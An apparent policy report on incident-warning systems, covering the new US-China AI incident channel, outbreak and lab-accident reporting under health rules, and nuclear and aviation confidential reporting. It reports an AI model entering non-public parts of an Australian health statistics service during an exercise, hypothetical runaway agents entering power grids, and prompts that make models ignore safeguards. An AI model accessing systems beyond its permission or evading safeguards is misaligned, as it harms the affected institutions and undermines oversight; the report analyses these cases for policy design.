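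In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers opened the next year, with staff on duty around the clock. They mostly handle routine messages, such as notices that arms treaties require. Under New START alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. This gives the staff constant practice, which leaders' hotlines lack.

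An emergency warning can fail if it does not reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia weeks in advance that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. The alarm lasted only minutes, but it happened even though Norway had done everything a duty to notify would have required.

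### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China have had direct lines since the late 1990s, but these have worked poorly in crises. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In April 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get an answer from Chinese officials. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

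The equipment worked in these cases, but Chinese officials may have needed time to agree on a position before anyone could speak. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger. Chinese military writers have long argued that crisis lines encourage American forces to operate near China's coast by making it safer. A new line for AI will not remove these reasons for not answering.

### The US-China AI channel

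Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Lim and Kok, however, report that the leaders discussed an official dialogue there but did not formalise it.

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026), Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the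 two countries' trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

Trump and Xi approved the idea at their summit in Washington that week. Each government then published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
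| **Subject** | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while Beijing kept "AI". The difference in terms is harmless, but neither side's account defines an incident, which is a more important omission.

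The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if a military AI system makes a mistake.

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. China's public summary did not list the same topics (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

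It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had announced a separate date. Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen on November 19, and the news aggregator BigGo Finance reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", without describing any. On November 24, a caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. By early December, there was no clear public sign that officials had held a separate session. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, but officials would still need to write the alert procedures.

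### What the two governments have not settled

Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security and in November of "serious" ones. Neither description makes clear whether a case like Australia's would meet the threshold for a warning. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that its model had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service in June, during an internal exercise, and that the company had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington might consider it a minor technical fault and Beijing might consider it espionage. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, calls who decides what is serious a central disagreement and predicts that China will insist on equal treatment.

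The trigger suggested earlier for the American state laws, a model entering an outside system without permission, would also work for warnings between governments. It should cover likely entries, as the nuclear convention covers likely releases. The two governments would need a second trigger, like the one in the 1971 agreement, for events that stay inside one country but could look to the other like preparation for an attack.

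Neither government has named the office that will send and receive alerts. Treasury Secretary Bessent runs the American side of the talks, but a finance ministry is an odd place for such an office. It would need people on duty at all hours who understand AI and can quickly reach the cybersecurity agencies and the armed forces.

It would also need to hear from companies. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement is missing. The gap is serious in the United States, because California's law gives developers 15 days to report an incident that Washington would need to warn Beijing about within hours. A federal rule could fix this by requiring developers to call the alert desk as soon as a model gets out.

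The governments have not said what the recipient of a warning should do, or what happens if one side fails to warn the other. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens after a failure to report. This goes further than anything the White House has announced. The commentary may not reflect Beijing's negotiating position, but it suggests that some people close to the Chinese government want such rules as well as a hotline.

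A useful first message could be short, stating which networks the model had reached, when the event began, how to recognise and block the model's activity, and whether its developer still had control. The recipient could confirm receipt, ask questions and agree to delay any retaliation for a few hours while both sides checked the facts. Agreement to a delay would be the hardest to obtain, since a government under attack might not want to wait.

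### A mistaken report about a Chinese ship

An American near miss in the spring of 2026 is a hard test for any such channel. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that during the war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how this happened:

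1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which made it look reliable.
4. The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board.
5. Officials re-examined the evidence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

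CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. A Huxiu commentary reports that China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter. It also suggests that the near miss led to the AI channel, because Bessent made his proposal two days after CNN's story. The timing is weak evidence, as the two governments had been discussing an AI dialogue since May.

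The channel would probably not have prevented the boarding. Nobody sends an AI incident alert while they believe the AI is right. The Americans also suspected the ship of smuggling, and a call to Beijing would have warned it. The safeguard that worked, though very late, was a person checking the evidence.

An emergency channel between the two governments could have helped if the boarding had gone ahead. The United States could have admitted the error within minutes of finding it and told China that its forces were leaving. China might not have believed an explanation that blamed a chatbot, but it would have had a reason to wait before responding.

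Governments have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1993, the United States wrongly suspected the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. It raised the matter with China, and after weeks of argument, China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, which found none of the suspected chemicals. The affair humiliated China and caused lasting anger, but nobody boarded the ship by force, which would have been much more dangerous.

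### How a warning changes the recipient's judgement

The main argument for emergency warnings between rivals is that an accident can look like an attack. A runaway AI agent leaves many of the same traces as a state hacker, and the victim may have to decide how to respond before knowing which it faces. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche raises this danger for the United States and China in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and argues that they still lack shared criteria for warning each other.

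Suppose an agent from country A gets into country B's power grid. From past experience, B thinks there is a 30% chance that A did it deliberately. A would send a warning after 80% of accidents, but would also send a false warning after 20% of attacks to delay B's response. B can update its estimate based on whether it receives a warning.

| What B knows | Chance that it was an attack |
|---|---|
| There is no channel | 30% |
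| There is a channel, and A sends a warning | 10% |
| There is a channel, and A stays silent | 63% |

The second row shows the benefit, because a government that would retaliate at 30% might wait at 10%. The last row shows a danger that supporters of hotlines seldom mention. Once B expects warnings, it sees silence as a sign of guilt, even if A's government is silent only because the company responsible has not told it. A channel without fast reporting from companies could therefore make some accidents more dangerous.

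Governments are partly right to worry that a warning reveals weakness. Chow reports that former American officials support AI talks because they offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, and it may make them wary of sharing information. The best answer is to limit what a warning contains. If government A warns government B about an AI agent, B needs to know how to block the agent but not how A trained it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. A also has less to hide if the agent is already inside B's computers.

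A warning can also be a lie. The Soviet Union lied about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, and an attacker could describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident. If A lied as often as it told the truth, its warnings would leave B's estimate of the chance of an attack at 30%. Details that B can check make lying harder. If an attacker could produce a convincing false warning only 5% of the time, a warning in the example would lower B's estimate to about 3%. B should still disconnect the affected computers either way, since that protects it from both accidents and attacks.

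The strongest objection is that China will not answer, given its record. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. That recognition is enough to set up a system, but using it in a crisis takes more. Regular practice would help, and the risk reduction centers offer a model. American and Chinese staff could exchange a test message every day and give notice of large cybersecurity exercises, so that they would already be in regular contact when a real alert came.

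Written alerts are also more likely than telephone calls to work when the other government is not responding. If an American official calls to warn that an agent is heading for Chinese hospitals and nobody answers, the warning is lost. A Chinese engineer who receives the agent's technical signature in writing can block it even while the foreign ministry refuses to speak to Washington.

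## Reporting outbreaks and laboratory accidents

Governments must report a dangerous disease outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing it, but they usually have no duty to tell anyone abroad about a laboratory accident. An outbreak and a laboratory accident can be the same event, because an escaped virus may go unnoticed until people outside the laboratory fall ill.

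### How the International Health Regulations work

The duty to report outbreaks comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), which took their present form in 2005 and had 197 member states by the end of 2025. They cover more than infectious disease. Contaminated food, chemical agents and radiation can also count, as the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* explains. National officials who learn of a possible emergency ask four questions:

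1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. For example, if a hospital has five patients with severe pneumonia that no test can explain, the government must report it even without any sign of spread, because the illness is both serious and unusual. WHO's flowchart also requires states to report every case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype, whatever the answers.

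The 24-hour reporting deadline runs from the end of the assessment, and under the rules, national officials should be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours. A report can therefore arrive three days after those officials hear of an outbreak and still be on time. Delays before the news reaches them do not count toward the deadline.

WHO can use news reports, messages from doctors or information from other states to learn of a possible outbreak before the government concerned reports it. It can then ask that government to confirm the information, and the government has 24 hours to send a first reply. If the government refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO can tell other states what it knows. WHO normally keeps a state's own notification confidential until the disease has spread abroad or meets another condition in the rules. This reduces the harm a state risks by reporting,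 but it can also delay the warning to neighbours.

The IHR contain no sanctions. States that disagree can negotiate, ask WHO's director-general to help, or go to arbitration if both sides consent. The use of unofficial sources is the nearest thing to enforcement, because it makes outbreaks harder for governments to hide.

### SARS and the rules of 2005

People in Guangdong, in southern China, began to fall ill with an unusual pneumonia in November 2002. WHO asked the Chinese government about rumours of an epidemic in February 2003, and on February 11 China reported 305 cases and five deaths. Ten days later, a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong. He infected other guests, who carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

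China continued to hide cases in Beijing until April, when a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that the official figures were false. The government then dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's count from 37 cases to 339. SARS eventually killed 774 people worldwide.

China had not broken the health regulations of the time, which required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever and so did not cover a new disease. The 2005 revision replaced that list with the four questions, set the 24-hour deadline and gave WHO the right to act on unofficial reports. It also created the "public health emergency of international concern", WHO's formal global alert.

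### Ebola and COVID-19

The West African Ebola epidemic probably began with the death of a small child in Guinea in December 2013. Guinea identified the disease and reported it to WHO in March 2014. The three-month delay arose mainly because local clinics could not test for Ebola, and a duty to report does not help when nobody has recognised the outbreak.

WHO then took until August 8 to declare an emergency, by which time almost 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, concluded in 2015 that WHO had no good excuse for the delay. It also found that almost a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other restrictions that WHO had not recommended.

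COVID-19 was a harder test, because a powerful government controlled the early information.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **December 31, 2019** | Wuhan's health commission announces 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia, and WHO's staff find the notice online |
| **January 1, 2020** | WHO asks China to confirm the reports |
| **January 3** | China replies |
| **January 11** | A team in Shanghai publishes the virus's genetic sequence without official permission |
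| **January 20** | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| **January 30** | WHO declares an emergency |

Unexplained pneumonia with several severe cases clearly passed the four-question test, and China's reply on January 3 missed the 24-hour deadline. The right to use unofficial sources worked well, since WHO learned of the outbreak from a website. But that right did not let WHO force China to release the genetic sequence, which at least one Chinese laboratory had by January 2.

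In May 2021, an independent panel led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, concluded that WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency by January 22, 2020. The panel was at least as critical of most governments, which waited through February to see what would happen although they had been warned. It wanted WHO to be able to publish information without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. A separate committee that reviewed the International Health Regulations blamed states that had not followed the rules more than the rules themselves.

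### Why openness is expensive

Mexico reported a new strain of influenza promptly in April 2009. Dunia Rassy and Richard Smith (2013) estimated that the country then lost almost a million foreign visitors over five months, which cost it about $2.8 billion. Its pork trade also suffered, although people do not catch influenza from eating pork. The report did not cause the whole loss, because 2009 was a year of recession and some tourists would have stayed away however the news had come out. Losses of this size could still discourage other governments from reporting outbreaks promptly.

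Scientists in Botswana and South Africa discovered the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021. South Africa told WHO on November 24 and announced the discovery the next day. Within hours, Britain said it would suspend flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed their own restrictions. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken on November 19 and 23, so it had reached Europe before South Africa's announcement. South Africa's government compared the bans to punishment for its skill in genetic sequencing. South African scientists warned that the loss of flights was delaying laboratory supplies.

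Governments have a reasonable argument for such bans, because they owe protection to their own people and an early ban can sometimes slow a disease long enough to prepare hospitals. The IHR allow restrictions stricter than WHO recommends if scientific evidence supports them, and states must explain significant ones to WHO. But the Omicron bans singled out the countries that had looked hardest for new variants, while travellers from European countries where the variant was already spreading faced fewer limits.

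One remedy is to pay countries that report. The World Bank opened a pandemic insurance scheme in 2017, but it paid only after a disease had caused enough deaths and spread far enough. Its COVID-19 payments of about $196 million came in spring 2020, when the virus was already almost everywhere. A scheme meant to encourage early warning would have to pay soon after notification. It would sometimes pay for false alarms, but these would cost little compared with a pandemic.

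### The 2024 amendments

States amended the International Health Regulations (IHR) on June 1, 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) calls them the most significant reform since the rules that followed SARS. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", make equity and solidarity guiding principles, and set up a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer states.

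They do much less to make governments report. The threshold of two "yes" answers and the 24-hour deadline remain, and there are still no penalties. States also rejected a proposal, supported by the Ebola panel, to add a lower level of alert for events that fall short of an emergency. A new committee of member states will oversee how countries apply the rules, but it must be "non-punitive". Before the committee first met, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) complained in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight* that its draft procedures would leave states too little control over WHO's staff.

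Amendments to the IHR bind every member that does not reject them within ten months. Eleven members rejected them. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines mainly needed more time for their parliaments to approve the changes. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political objections.

HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) announced the American decision. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the amendments could undermine "our sovereign right to determine our own health policy", according to 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). The text gives this objection little support, because it describes WHO's recommendations as non-binding and affirms each state's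 right to make its own health laws. A government could still fear that WHO's advice would create political pressure at home. The United States left WHO in January 2026, which makes its future reporting less certain whatever the amendments say.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The IHR require states to report outbreaks, but they do not clearly require them to share virus samples. Indonesia exposed this gap in 2007 when it stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on a system for exchanging samples for vaccines, but it covers only influenza.

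The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on May 20, 2025, would extend this idea to other diseases. The planned exchange has four steps:

1. A country that finds a pathogen with pandemic potential shares samples and the genetic sequence.
2. Companies that join the system use them to develop vaccines, medicines and tests.
3. In a pandemic, each of these companies aims to set aside 20% of its output for WHO. It donates at least half of that share and sells the rest at affordable prices.
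4. WHO distributes the products according to risk and need.

The details belong in an annex, which states must adopt before they can sign the Agreement, as PAHO notes. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. In September they still disagreed about which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and databases could take part, and how to oversee the system (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). France's ambassador for global health, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). On November 13, WHO gave May 2027 as the new target (*Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

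Broader political support for the project is strong but shallow. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness in October by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes a civil society alliance that found few measurable commitments in the declaration. Several European governments voted in favour but distanced themselves from its passages on technology transfer and patents.

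The exchange would give countries a reason to share samples, but a weaker reason to report outbreaks early. WHO would distribute vaccines by need, so a country that hid its first cases would have the same claim to vaccines as one that reported promptly. This is fair to the people of the country that hid its cases, because the decision wasn't theirs. Rewards for early reporting would therefore have to take another form, such as money or a promise to keep borders open for trade.

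### Where the duty to report laboratory accidents ends

No treaty on laboratory accidents resembles the 1986 convention on nuclear ones. Some accidents still fall under other rules.

| What happens | Must the state report it abroad? |
|---|---|
| **A worker catches SARS or smallpox** | Yes. The IHR require a report of a single case, whatever its source |
| **A dangerous virus escapes, but nobody is ill yet** | Yes, if the event meets two of the four IHR criteria |
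| **A genetically modified organism escapes and may cross a border** | Yes, if the state belongs to the Cartagena Protocol and serious harm is likely |
| **A worker catches an infection that is unlikely to spread** | Usually not |
| **A safety cabinet fails, but a filter catches the virus** | Usually not |

The second row depends on how the IHR define an "event", which includes "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", so a laboratory escape can count before anyone falls ill. But the government decides whether the risk of spread is significant, and it may not know about the accident. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on modified organisms, is mainly about protecting biodiversity, and the United States is not a party. EU law adds some duties within Europe.

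There is no duty to report a laboratory accident simply because it happened. A laboratory could have the same dangerous failure every month, and other countries would have no right to know until one threatened them.

### Known and suspected escapes

SARS infected laboratory workers in three places soon after the epidemic ended. In September 2003, a student in Singapore caught it from samples that his laboratory had accidentally contaminated. In December, a military scientist in Taipei caught it while cleaning up a spill, then flew to Singapore for a conference, but neither he nor the student infected anyone else.

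The third case was much more serious. Two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS in the spring of 2004, apparently because staff were working with virus they wrongly believed they had killed. One of them travelled by train between Beijing and Anhui province while ill. Seven other people caught the disease, and the researcher's mother, who had been caring for her, died. Almost a month passed between the researcher's first symptoms and the public announcement.

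Authorities in all three places reported the infections to WHO as cases of SARS. But if the Beijing laboratory had discovered before anyone fell ill that its method for killing the virus did not work, no international rule would have clearly required it to warn other laboratories using the same method.

The origin of an influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 is less certain. Scientists first detected it in China and the Soviet Union and found that it was almost identical to strains from about 1950. Influenza normally changes every year, so the virus had probably been frozen for most of that time. It mainly infected people under about 25, who had no immunity from the earlier strains. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall (2015) consider a failed vaccine trial more likely than an ordinary laboratory accident. The evidence for human involvement is strong, but nobody has published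 the laboratory records that could show how it happened.

The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed. WHO's expert group said in June 2025 that most of the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it requested. A trusted system for reporting accidents might have provided some of that information at the start. It would not have helped if officials had been determined to hide an accident, as the Soviet government was after Sverdlovsk.

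### What the accident figures can show

Most international surveys of laboratory infections count published cases. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues (2024) searched the literature from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 infected people and 16 pathogen escapes from laboratories. Such surveys can show how people get infected but not how often, because many laboratories never publish their accidents and nobody knows how many people work with each pathogen.

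Canada has much better figures. Since the end of 2015, its licensed laboratories have had to report exposures to all but the least dangerous pathogens and toxins. Failing to report is an offence, and the Public Health Agency of Canada (2025) can respond by carrying out more inspections or changing a laboratory's licence. The duty does not cover untreated samples such as blood, or laboratories exempt from licensing, although those laboratories can report voluntarily.

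Canadian laboratories had 71 confirmed exposures affecting 132 people in 2024, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025). One exposure led to a confirmed infection and two to suspected infections. The rate was 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences. Annual rates since 2016 have ranged from 38.2 in 2022 to 95.4 in 2018. Human factors, such as a slip or a skipped step, contributed to 62% of the 2024 exposures. Laboratories must report without delay, but the median report came five days after the incident.

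From 2016 to 2024, the agency recorded 507 exposures and 14 confirmed infections, or about one confirmed infection for every 640 years that a licence was active. This rate suggests that infections are rare in everyday laboratory work, although most of the licences are for less dangerous pathogens. It cannot be used to estimate how likely a laboratory is to start an epidemic, because such events are too rare.

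Even when reporting is mandatory, the figures depend on laboratories reporting honestly. Government public health laboratories reported 262 exposures per 1,000 licences in 2024, while private companies reported 11.5. Companies may do safer work, have fewer people under each licence or report a smaller share of their exposures. Tran and colleagues' figures cannot separate these explanations.

### An international reporting system

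Tran and colleagues describe Canada as one of the few countries with a dedicated system for reporting laboratory exposures. Australia, Singapore and the United States have narrower ones. An international system could warn other laboratories early about faulty equipment or methods, and help health officials trace contacts who have crossed a border.

If 20,000 laboratories around the world had exposures at Canada's 2024 rate, they would produce about 1,350 reports a year, most of them about a needle prick or a spill that harmed nobody. A sensible reporting system would therefore require a report within 24 hours only for an infection or possible escape involving a pathogen that could spread between people. Laboratories could report other incidents to national authorities, which would share yearly totals and the main causes.

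States could add the urgent part to the IHR without a new treaty, by listing such accidents alongside the four diseases they must always report. Governments would then have little freedom to decide that an escape is not significant. But several states have rejected much milder amendments, and governments with secret defence laboratories would probably resist. These governments have never included a general record of accidents in their yearly declarations under the BWC.

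Supporters also have to address the penalties a country may face for disclosure, such as the travel bans imposed on South Africa after it reported the Omicron variant in 2021. A country that reported every laboratory accident would look more dangerous than one that reported none. Its neighbours might ban travel from it, and its own voters might demand that the laboratory be closed. Security officials also worry that thieves could use detailed reports to locate dangerous pathogens. Leaving the names of laboratories out of the shared reports would reduce both problems, but it would also make it harder for the public to hold a careless laboratory to account.

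Poorer countries would need help to take part. A laboratory without a reliable test for an infection cannot report that a worker has caught it, just as Guinea's clinics could not report Ebola before they could identify it. Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United States could begin sooner by agreeing on common definitions for the reports they already collect. Their current figures are too different to compare, so nobody can tell which country's safety rules work best.

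## Confidential sharing of safety failures within an industry

Canadian laboratories report their accidents to an agency that can change their licences, which gives those worried about their licences a reason to report less. Confidential reporting is meant to remove that reason by limiting who sees a report and often by protecting the sender from punishment.

Protecting people who report mistakes matters most for near misses, because often only the people who made the mistake know about it. A pilot who descends too low and recovers has little reason to tell anyone if reporting it could mean losing their licence, even though others could learn a lot from it. Suppose six companies have the same hidden weakness, and each has an independent 10% chance of discovering it through a near miss in a given year. If all six share what they learn, each company's chance of finding out rises from 10% to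 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%.

Confidentiality encourages companies to share their failures candidly, but it also keeps that information from the public. As a result, customers cannot choose the safer company, victims may be unable to prove negligence, and voters cannot tell whether a regulator is doing its job.

### Three Mile Island and INPO

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they found the mistake in time, and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. Operators at other plants with reactors of the same design never received a clear warning. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and much of the reactor core melted.

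American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. A panel set up by President Carter had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities also had a selfish motive, since another accident anywhere could have led the government to close all their plants. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than a hundred interviews to explain how INPO turned this fear into better practice. Its system has five parts:

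1. **Peer inspection.** INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spend two weeks at each plant about every two years. The plant's managers then write a response that sets out what they will fix, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes.
2. **Private ratings.** INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades.
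3. **Pressure between chief executives.** At a yearly conference, the heads of the utilities learn how their plants compare. A poor grade is embarrassing in front of people who could suffer from the next accident.
4. **Insurance.** The utilities own a joint insurer, which has taken INPO's grades into account in its premiums. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance at all. Under a federal law, every reactor owner must also help pay for a serious accident at anyone else's plant, up to more than $150 million per reactor.
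5. **A regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a utility or close its plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the other parts depend on the regulator. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO can persuade utilities partly because they know the NRC could step in.

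### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. The number of events that the NRC considered significant fell from about 2.4 per reactor in 1985 to 0.1 in 1997. The typical plant could produce about 63% of its maximum output in 1980 and almost 90% in 2000. This increase in available output shows better reliability, but it is also some evidence of better safety, because a well-maintained plant has fewer unplanned shutdowns.

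These figures do not prove that INPO caused the improvement. The NRC also made reforms after Three Mile Island, including tougher training rules and more inspectors based at plants. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises this growth in regulation and enforcement, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* also credits the NRC's reforms. In the 1990s, competition in electricity markets gave owners another reason to run their plants well. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), even INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' own staff most of the credit.

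Rees's interviews and cases such as Peach Bottom make it likely that INPO helped, but nobody can say by how much. It has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor vessel's lid. The damage had built up for years without INPO or the NRC noticing.

### WANO and Fukushima

Chernobyl persuaded nuclear operators elsewhere that they shared the danger, and in May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. It copied INPO's peer inspections but had no common insurer or international regulator to back it. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO inspected plants less often than INPO did. Its inspections concentrated on daily operation and mostly left out plant design and readiness for a severe accident.

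That omission mattered at Fukushima, where a WANO team could have judged the control room excellent without asking about the sea wall. In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner, TEPCO, estimated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, far above what the plant could withstand, but the company did not strengthen its defences in time.

In October 2011, WANO's members agreed to expand its inspections, which now cover emergency preparation, severe accidents, stored fuel and some aspects of design. They also agreed to inspections of company headquarters and of every plant at least once every four years, with a follow-up visit to each plant in between. WANO later added private grades. It still cannot close a plant, so a careless operator in a country with a weak regulator has less to fear than a careless American operator.

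Regulators have their own channel, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. It began in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident. A national coordinator, usually at the regulator, submits reports on the causes and lessons of events, and experts in other member countries can read them. The public gets only a summary every few years. The system receives roughly 80 reports a year, though there are more than 400 reactors worldwide. The number is low partly because members are supposed to report only events with useful lessons for others, but probably also because some regulators share little.

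### How pilots report mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports on the FAA's behalf. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

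1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other worker sends NASA a report.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter for details.
3. They remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who keeps it as proof of filing.
4. They put many of the anonymous reports in a public database and warn the FAA and airlines about urgent hazards.

The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it. If it learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the reporter filed within 10 days, did not break the rules deliberately, and had not been found in violation by the FAA in the previous five years. These protections do not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots who were not qualified to fly.

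The system receives about 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. This volume is good evidence that people trust the system, but it doesn't measure safety.

NASA publishes reports of aviation incidents without naming who made the mistake, whereas INPO shares both the names and the incidents only within the nuclear industry. NASA can publish its reports because there are so many pilots that a report without a name rarely identifies anyone. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so an anonymous account of an escaped agent might make its developer easy to identify.

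### What AI developers share

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main confidential channel between AI developers. Its members, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- **Weaknesses in models**, such as a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Threats from outsiders**, such as signs that a group is trying to steal a model.
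- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as an ability to help build biological weapons or to act without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum added in a May 2026 brief that members may use what they receive only for safety and security. None of the six is Chinese. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is looking at ways to include governments.

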